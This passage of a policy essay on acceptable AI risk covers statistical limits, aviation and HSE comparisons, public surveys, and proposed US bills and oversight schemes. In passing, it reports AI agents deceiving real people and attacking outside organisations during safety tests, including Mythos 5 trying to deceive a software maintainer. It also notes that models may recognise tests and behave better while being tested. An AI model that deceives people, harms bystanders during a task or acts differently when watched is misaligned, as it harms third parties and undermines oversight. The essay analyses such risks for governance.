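Attackers create a more serious problem because they violate the rule's assumption that real use resembles the trials, with each conversation drawn at random from the same pool. An attacker looks for the one wording in ten million that works, then uses it repeatedly and may share it. A filter that failed once in ten million random trials could fail every time against that attacker. Aircraft parts don't face this problem in ordinary service, because nobody is searching for the load that will break them.

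Finally, a trial can reveal only failures that the tester can recognise. Before July 2026, a tester who counted only successful hacks could have recorded thousands of clean runs without checking whether agents were deceiving real people. HSE tells its staff not to treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it gives some weight to long, thorough searches that find nothing. Such searches are less reassuring when a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

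Aviation faced part of this problem when aircraft systems became too complex to test in every possible state. The FAA now accepts development assurance for such systems. Engineers write down everything the system must do, check that the list is complete, and verify that the design meets it, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. AI developers can't easily use this method, because a model learns its behaviour in training and nobody writes a complete design that an inspector could compare with the requirements.

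### Whether to set a number anyway

People can support numerical limits even if they doubt the estimates. Outsiders can correct a figure, such as the guess about how many groups would attempt a chemical attack, only if the developer states it. A limit written down beforehand is also harder to raise once a profitable model is ready.

Figures are also needed to see whether spending on safety is consistent. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that officials make more use of common money values for preventing deaths and other harms, partly so that they do more where the benefits justify it and less where they don't. If one AI company spends £5 million to prevent a single break-in while another refuses to spend £5,000 to prevent one, moving some of the first company's effort to the second company's problem would probably make the public safer.

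The main objection is false precision. A developer can multiply three guesses and announce a risk of 1 in 7,300, and readers may trust that figure more than the guesses justify. The developer can also adjust the guesses until the result falls just below the limit. HSE, which has used such estimates for decades, warns that relying on them alone can lead to decisions that aren't safe enough. Safety consultants who work with HSE's figures have also complained about them. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, argues that industry often gets such targets wrong.

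Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing had rated a malfunction of that system as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. The strictest requirements, including the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, therefore didn't apply. The numerical limits were the same as for every other airliner, but Boeing had put the failure in the wrong category because it was wrong about how pilots would respond.

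A number may also not show who bears the risk and whether they chose it. HSE allowed for this in gas safety by continuing to enforce the rules against careless landlords after the average risk had fallen below its lowest boundary.

These objections are strong against letting a company pass a test merely by producing a small enough number, but much weaker against using a number as a ceiling. Under a ceiling, evidence of a higher risk stops the activity, but an estimate of a lower one doesn't excuse the company from further precautions. HSE and the FAA both use their figures in roughly this way. For an AI test programme, a ceiling on observed break-ins would be the easiest to enforce because it needs no forecast. The tester would have to stop after a set number and explain what went wrong before starting again. This wouldn't prevent a catastrophe caused by the first break-in, so for those dangers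 the FAA's ban on single points of failure is probably the better rule to borrow.

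## Surveys of how much risk the public accepts

Britain's HSE based its risk limit for workers on the highest risk that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted. That reasoning assumes that people who put up with a risk have accepted it. Researchers have argued about this assumption since the 1960s, and many now ask people directly how much risk they accept.

### Behaviour and questionnaires

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He assumed that society had found a nearly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, so existing death rates would show how much risk people accept. He estimated the chance of death per hour for each activity and measured its benefit by what people spent on it or what it added to their income.

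Starr concluded that, for equal benefits, people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from risks imposed on them, such as those from electricity supply. By comparison, HSE's limit for the public is only ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Starr also found that tolerated risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He estimated that a large conventional power station caused about four deaths a year, and judged nuclear plants against that figure.

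Otway and Cohen (1975) re-examined Starr's analysis in *Revealed Preferences* and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions and his handling of limited data. Behaviour also shows only what people chose from the options they had. For example, a family that rents beside a busy road because it can't afford anything else may not find the traffic acceptable.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Participants judged either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and then how much safer each ought to be. The researchers told them that a risk was acceptable, even if not ideal, when making the activity safer wouldn't be worth the drawbacks. Participants still thought most existing risks were too high. They saw little connection between an activity's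 existing risk and its benefits, but they were willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had found.

The participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people chose it and whether scientists understood it. This study and later ones found that people want stricter control of risks they dread and risks that are unfamiliar. This helps explain why many people worry more about nuclear power than about cars, which kill far more people. Slovic and colleagues later suggested that dread might also explain much of Starr's thousandfold gap, because the risks imposed on people could often kill many at once.

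If people say existing risks are too high, Starr can't treat those risks as accepted. His defenders can reply that participants who ask for cars to be ten times safer don't have to pay for the added safety, and that 76 members of a civic group don't represent a country. Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the research in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold.

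There is little data for applying Starr's method to AI, which hasn't existed in its present form long enough for society to settle on a balance between its risks and benefits. The billion people who use ChatGPT may accept its risks to themselves, but their use doesn't show what risks bystanders accept. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questionnaires.

### Driverless cars

Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019). According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the researchers described death rates either per kilometre driven or per head of population. Respondents chose from "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

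The researchers then compared the death rates at which equal shares of respondents accepted each kind of car. If 60% accepted human drivers at ten deaths per 100,000 people but driverless cars only at two, for example, driverless cars would have to be five times as safe. The researchers found that driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe for the risk to be tolerable. Using a worldwide rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people, ASIS, an association of security professionals, put the tolerable level at about three to five. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's, which Liu and colleagues treated as the "broadly acceptable" level.

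Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, which would make them about ten times as safe by that measure. That would meet the first standard but not the second.

In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu called the results "not conclusive" and said the team expected to repeat the research in more countries and with more people. In 2021 Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan published three studies with 4,566 participants, who also demanded very high safety. One reason was that many people believe they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she crashes half as often as the average driver won't expect to be safer in a car that is 30% safer than average.

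Requiring self-driving cars to be very safe before release can also lead to more deaths. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year somewhere, replacing them with cars that are twice as safe would save 500 lives a year. Waiting ten years for cars that are five times as safe would therefore allow 5,000 deaths that the first cars would have prevented. The Tianjin questions were about riding in a car, and pedestrians might answer differently from passengers.

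### The chance of catastrophe people would accept

Most polls on AI measure how worried people are. In June 2026, for example, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. 52% said they were more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned. A worried person might still accept a risk for a large enough benefit, so these answers don't show how much risk the public would accept.

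Researchers in Australia came closer in 2025, when they asked 933 people about specific trade-offs. One of them, Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three main results:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.
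- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

The aviation question is the weakest of the three because, unlike the other two, it lets respondents ask for safety without giving anything up. The last result is striking because the trade looks good if respondents count only their own expected years of life. Someone with 40 years left would lose 0.4 years on average from a 1% chance of immediate death, and would gain nearly 20. People who refused may have misjudged the odds, but they may also have cared about their children, strangers or whether humanity survives, which that calculation leaves out.

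Noetel's claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying needs more caution. He puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year, so the claim implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI. That is an average calculated from forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, rather than a count of current deaths. Respondents who asked for aviation-level safety may also have been thinking of ordinary accidents.

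Good evidence is much harder to find on how often people would tolerate the smaller harms that testers and developers have actually been risking, such as break-ins at strangers' companies for the sake of safety testing, or a chatbot failing a suicidal user.

### Slower development and whom people trust

Three polls in September 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) offered more choices. The polling firm Public First ran the third poll for Politico, and its figures here come from a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026).

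| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace, or too slowly | 64% too fast, about 25% right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for what US companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico | Pause more advanced systems, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
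| Politico | Fall behind other countries for the sake of safety, or take the risk in order to lead | 43% fall behind, 37% take the risk |

Public support for restricting AI depends on which alternatives and drawbacks a poll mentions. Support for a halt was 30% when people could choose to slow down instead, and 48% when the main alternative was to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but only 43% in Politico's poll would let the country fall behind for safety.

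Americans have little trust in the companies that now make most of these decisions. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. This result is more credible because Anthropic, as an AI company, had no obvious reason to want it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

No alternative has majority support either. Independent experts had the most support in Anthropic's survey, at 43%. More than 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, but 39% of Labow's respondents trusted neither main party to handle it well. People may want public oversight without trusting the politicians who would run it.

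### The public compared with AI researchers and company staff

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how American voters and AI experts rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more serious than experts did, and more often wanted slower AI progress. Both groups preferred that international bodies, rather than national governments or companies, manage most of the risk.

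Company staff may differ from the public mainly in what they expect AI to do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees largely the same questions. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff, but 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Staff with these expectations could reasonably accept more risk, because they foresee larger benefits, or less, because they foresee a more dangerous technology. The main findings concern capabilities and jobs, so they don't show whether staff would accept more risk or less.

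Experts sometimes see at least as much danger as everyone else. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, they put the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 above 10% if current practices continued. But the study's examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far milder than many people would picture.

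There is little good evidence on whether insiders would accept a higher chance of disaster than the public. These surveys mostly compare what people expect to happen, but two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% can still disagree about whether to continue.

### Wording, tiny probabilities and deliberation

Question wording affects experts' answers as well as the public's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that asked groups of researchers slightly different questions. In one group, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In another, asked about the same outcome caused by an inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the probability from all AI causes combined.

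Answers also depend on whether the question mentions AI. When Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction without offering a list, only 9% named AI. Two years later, 73% of Quinnipiac's American respondents said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The countries and dates differ, but many people who agree that AI is a danger when a pollster mentions it may seldom think about it otherwise.

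Opinions can also change more in one political group than in another. The share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, while the share of conservatives only went from 45% to 44%. A risk limit taken straight from polls might have to change with each new survey.

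Even careful respondents have difficulty with tiny probabilities. In a study from the 1970s, people judged that accidents killed about as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. In 1999, James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed surveys about paying for safety and found that when a reduction in risk was ten times larger, people usually offered much less than ten times as much money for it. The form of a questionnaire can make this worse. The 2024 survey of voters and experts recorded the chance of extinction on a slider that moved in steps of 1%, so the smallest answer above zero was 10,000 times one in a million, the yearly risk of death that HSE regards as very small.

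Supporters of deliberation reply that ordinary polls collect first reactions. A panel can hear evidence from both sides, question experts and learn that a 5% risk means one chance in 20, while a 0.5% risk means one in 200. South Korea tried this in 2017, when the government was deciding whether to finish two nuclear reactors. A panel of 471 citizens studied the arguments for about a month and then met for three days. About 36% were undecided at the start. By the end, 59.5% favoured finishing the reactors, and the government did so. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance.

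Deliberation can make answers better informed and less dependent on how a question is worded, though whoever chooses the experts and briefing papers can still influence the result. It also can't make up for missing evidence. The Korean panel could consult decades of records from working reactors, while an AI panel would hear estimates of the chance of catastrophe that, according to Noetel, range from 2% to 25% among AI researchers and company heads.

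Even a well-informed majority can't consent for everyone else. If 80% of Britons had approved AISI's July test, the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive would have had no more say in it. Refusing a risk can harm a minority too. Nearly half of the Americans in Anthropic's survey put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. If AI would produce such cures, some patients would die waiting for them during the ten-year delay that 80% of Australians supported.

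## Proposals for an outside decision-maker

Few Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed giving part of that decision to someone else, such as a government department, licensed inspector, industry body or citizens' panel. Most of these proposals cover releasing a model in far more detail than testing it.

### The FRONTIER Act

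The main bill before the US Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would require safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

The bill uses the cost-benefit rule that many philosophers criticise. A hypothetical model that brings benefits of $50 billion a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The bill sets no limit on the risk to any one person and has no test of whether the people at risk share in the benefits. Its definition of catastrophe is nearly the same as the one in California's law.

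Under the bill, developers would still decide, without needing approval, whether to release a model or use it internally. But companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private inspector licensed by the government. The inspector would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards meet the bill's standard. It couldn't veto a release, but it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

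The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but couldn't replace the Secretary's judgement with its own.

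The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On one reading, the Secretary would only have to show that the risk exists now, even if the disaster might be months away. That would make the power much easier to use than the word "imminent" suggests.

The FRONTIER Act addresses testing less than deployment. Giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer wouldn't have to publish a report first. A stop order can cover development, so it could probably apply to a test, but only if the test threatened a catastrophe. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's supporters, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face attack.

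The bill would improve reporting after a test goes wrong. Unlike California's law, it covers a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and it gives developers 72 hours to report. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Bystanders could also report incidents, but officials wouldn't have to review their reports. Bystanders could comment on draft regulations, as anyone can under US procedure.

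The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that month that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Anthropic's draft bill

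In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on roughly the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

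The proposals differ more in procedure than in threshold. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

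| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court |
| Who must prove the case | The Secretary, at a hearing after the order takes effect | The Commerce Department, before the court issues an order |
| Outside evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | The Commerce Department | Nobody, unless Congress passes another law |

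There is a reasonable case for using a court. The Secretary is a political appointee, and under the FRONTIER Act no court could normally lift a provisional order before it became final, so a hostile administration could keep a company's model off the market for weeks on weak evidence. Anthropic had already faced a sudden government ban on foreign users of Mythos 5. But a judge could review provisional orders within days and still let the government act first. Anthropic's draft goes much further, since the model would presumably stay available while the two sides argued.

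Both bills would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for advanced AI, including California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act preserves general laws that don't single out AI developers, so a nuisance suit like California's could probably still go ahead. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

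Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and containment failures. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also quotes him as saying that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company's opening offer matters because others will treat it as a starting point.

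### How the burden of proof changes the outcome

The side that has to prove its case usually loses when there is little evidence. Suppose developers produce 1,000 models, 100 of them are dangerous, and nobody knows which ones.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a weak test that flags 60% of the dangerous models and 40% of the safe ones will flag 420 models, 60 of them dangerous. A flagged model then has about a 14% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one still has about a 7% chance. With a strong test that flags 99% of the dangerous models and 1% of the safe ones, the chances are 92% for a flagged model and 0.1% for an unflagged one.

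| What somebody must prove | Result with the weak test | Result with the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Government: the chance of danger is above 50% | 1,000 released, 100 of them dangerous | 892 released, 1 of them dangerous |
| Government: the chance is above 10% | 580 released, 40 of them dangerous | 892 released, 1 of them dangerous |
| Developer: the chance is below 5% | None released, and 900 safe models withheld | 892 released, 1 of them dangerous |

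All three rules give the same result with the strong test, but with the weak test the first rule leads to releasing every model and the last to releasing none. Withholding every model is better than releasing every model only if releasing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as withholding a safe one. That is plausible for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but much less so for one that might give poor homework advice.

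The middle row shows that the level of proof matters, as well as who has to supply it. Neither bill gives that level as a percentage. The FRONTIER Act is probably closer to the middle row, because the Secretary has to show a "foreseeable and material" risk and courts would give the Secretary's judgement some weight. Anthropic's draft could be closer to the first row if judges wanted strong proof before shutting down a valuable product.

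Who bears the burden of proof also affects how good the tests become. A developer that must prove safety has a reason to pay for better tests. If the government must prove danger, weak tests help the developer, which also holds most of the evidence. US drug regulation puts the burden on the manufacturer, which has to run trials before it can sell a new drug.

A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go part of the way towards that system. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, which is not the same as having to pass the tests. Congress would receive a plan for a permanent system within 360 days, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

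Putting the whole burden of proving safety on developers has a serious drawback if no test can yet provide that proof. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticised a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that don't exist yet. A rule that required proof of safety from such methods would amount to a ban until someone developed them. Supporters of a pause might welcome that, but if lawmakers want a ban, they should vote for one openly.

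### Industry standards and certification

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules. A similar body for AI could hire specialists at industry salaries and update its standards faster than Congress can change a law.

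Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has urged certification for advanced AI. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, because a model without enough evidence wouldn't be certified. If the developer could release a model that failed, the certifier would only be giving advice, and the developer would still decide whether the risk was acceptable.

The main objection is that whoever examines the evidence effectively makes the decision, so if a certifier sees only the developer's summary, the developer has already made the most important judgement. A certifier would therefore need the kind of access that METR wants for incident investigators, and would have to publish its reasons.

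Certification could also cover test environments, which the two main US bills largely leave to developers. A certifier could check the controls that Anthropic now asks its outside testers to use, such as isolation and live monitoring. Engineers can inspect these controls, but they have no way yet to establish that a model will never attack a stranger. Bystanders would benefit from such checks, but they would have a say in the standards only if the certifying body gave them seats or consulted them.

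### Thresholds fixed in advance

At the 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Governments made a similar promise. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that 27 countries and the EU planned to define such thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. Both pledges called for input from a range of trusted outsiders.

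The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without agreed thresholds. Many of the companies published safety frameworks, but governments have set no common limit on harm.

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, published their recommendations that same month. They advise governments and developers to:

- compare a model with a suitable baseline and separate minimal from substantial increases in risk
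- estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harms
- leave a margin of safety for errors
- settle thresholds through discussion among many affected groups.

A margin of safety allows for error in the trials. Suppose a government decides that a model must not raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. If trials can be wrong by four points in either direction, the threshold should be six, so a model that scores seven would fail. Its true effect might be only three points, in which case the developer would lose some legitimate business, but it might also be 11, which is over the limit.

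Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds and favour affirmative safety, which requires developers to show that a risk is below the limit. They offer a template for setting limits and don't claim to draw final red lines. They concede that estimates for rare catastrophes often span a wide range instead of giving a clear line.

The proposed definition of intolerable risk is very broad, covering severe harm to public safety, inequality and an "unwelcome alteration of values". A government could count break-ins, but it would struggle to say when a change in values had become unwelcome, or to whom. The first official thresholds would probably work better if they were limited to a few harms that outsiders can measure.

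When a government sets a limit in advance, someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had trouble applying its own threshold for automated AI research, and a government that wrote that threshold into law would have the same trouble.

### Panels that include the public

A panel could bring the people at risk into the decision. For hacking tests, it might include security engineers, people who maintain widely used software, hospital IT staff and residents chosen by lot. The engineers would explain what could go wrong, and the whole panel would decide whether what could be learned from a test was worth the remaining risk to the public.

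In a guide to designing ethics boards for AI companies, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier discuss who should sit on a board and whether its decisions should bind the company. The University of Zurich's experience with non-binding advice showed how much the second choice matters. Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from outside the company, makes binding decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta can reject its advice on general policy.

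A panel can't examine every test, but, like an ethics review board, it could set standing conditions, perhaps once a year, and make testers justify any exceptions.

Panels have limits that better design won't remove. A British panel can't represent a software maintainer in Brazil, and members chosen by lot may defer to the most confident expert. But a panel would at least have asked AISI why its agents needed to be able to reach strangers, which no outsider is known to have asked before the July test.

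### One risky test under each plan

Suppose a developer wants to run 100 hacking tests on a new model with a live internet connection. The developer expects one or two of the tests to affect an outside organisation and thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. The table shows what would probably happen before testing began.

| Plan | Who decides | Who must prove what | Likely result | Voice for bystanders |
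|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | Commerce must show a catastrophic risk to stop the test | The test goes ahead | They can report incidents and comment on draft rules |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer | Commerce must persuade a court of a catastrophic risk | The test goes ahead | No clear role |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The developer, for its own tests | The developer must submit the model to official testing before release | The test goes ahead | No clear role |
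| Certification | The certifier, if its rules cover tests | The developer must show that its controls work | The test goes ahead with isolation or live monitoring | Depends on who writes the standards |
| Government thresholds | The government, in advance | The developer must show that the risk is below the limit | A limit on break-ins stops the test, but a limit on catastrophes doesn't | Affected groups help to set the limit |
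| Public panel | The panel | The developer must justify the risk to strangers | The panel probably asks for a closed test or volunteers first | Some of them are members |

The three American bills would probably all let the test proceed, because they mainly address catastrophes and releases. One or two ordinary break-ins would cause far less than the $1 billion in damage that both main bills treat as catastrophic. A short rule on isolation and monitoring, of the kind Subramanyam wanted, would protect these bystanders better than a stronger power to block models.

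Moving tests into government wouldn't reduce the need for an outside check on them either. AISI is a public body, and its agents still attacked strangers. The FRONTIER Act excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would do little to control an American institute that ran the same exercise.

### Delay, expertise, capture and rivals abroad

Developers object that outside approval would delay useful products. If a hypothetical medical model would save 1,000 lives a year, a 30-day review would lead to about 82 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the model could also cause a disaster that killed a million people, the review would be worth the delay if it lowered the probability of that disaster by more than about one in 12,000. A careful review could plausibly achieve this for a model with dangerous biological capabilities, but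 not if it only repeated the company's own checks. Regulators should therefore reserve long reviews for models that could do exceptional damage.

A second worry is that outsiders know less than the people who built the model. This is a good reason to make developers hand over evidence and answer questions, but it only weakly supports letting them make the final decision. The FRONTIER Act would give inspectors access to a developer's staff and systems and let them subcontract specialised work. Governments would still need enough experts of their own to judge whether inspections were done well. After the 737 MAX crashes, critics blamed the FAA partly for letting Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification on the agency's behalf.

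Capture is harder to prevent, because under both main bills the developer would choose and pay its inspector. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act would ban paying auditors based on the result in some audits, and an inspector could lose its licence for approving inadequate safeguards. But the bill would protect inspectors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

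A better answer is to stop companies from choosing their inspectors. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew someone might recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI has far fewer qualified inspectors than Gujarat had auditors, but a regulator could still assign and pay them, using a levy on developers.

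The last objection is that strict rules would let foreign rivals take the lead. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company that does business in the United States, so a Chinese developer couldn't avoid it while selling to Americans. But it would do little to restrict models that people build and use elsewhere. The government can weigh that disadvantage when it decides whether to block a release. The disadvantage is much smaller for rules about testing, because isolating a test network adds little to the cost of a frontier model. An international limit would address the objection more fully, but the governments that met in Seoul missed the first deadline they had set themselves.
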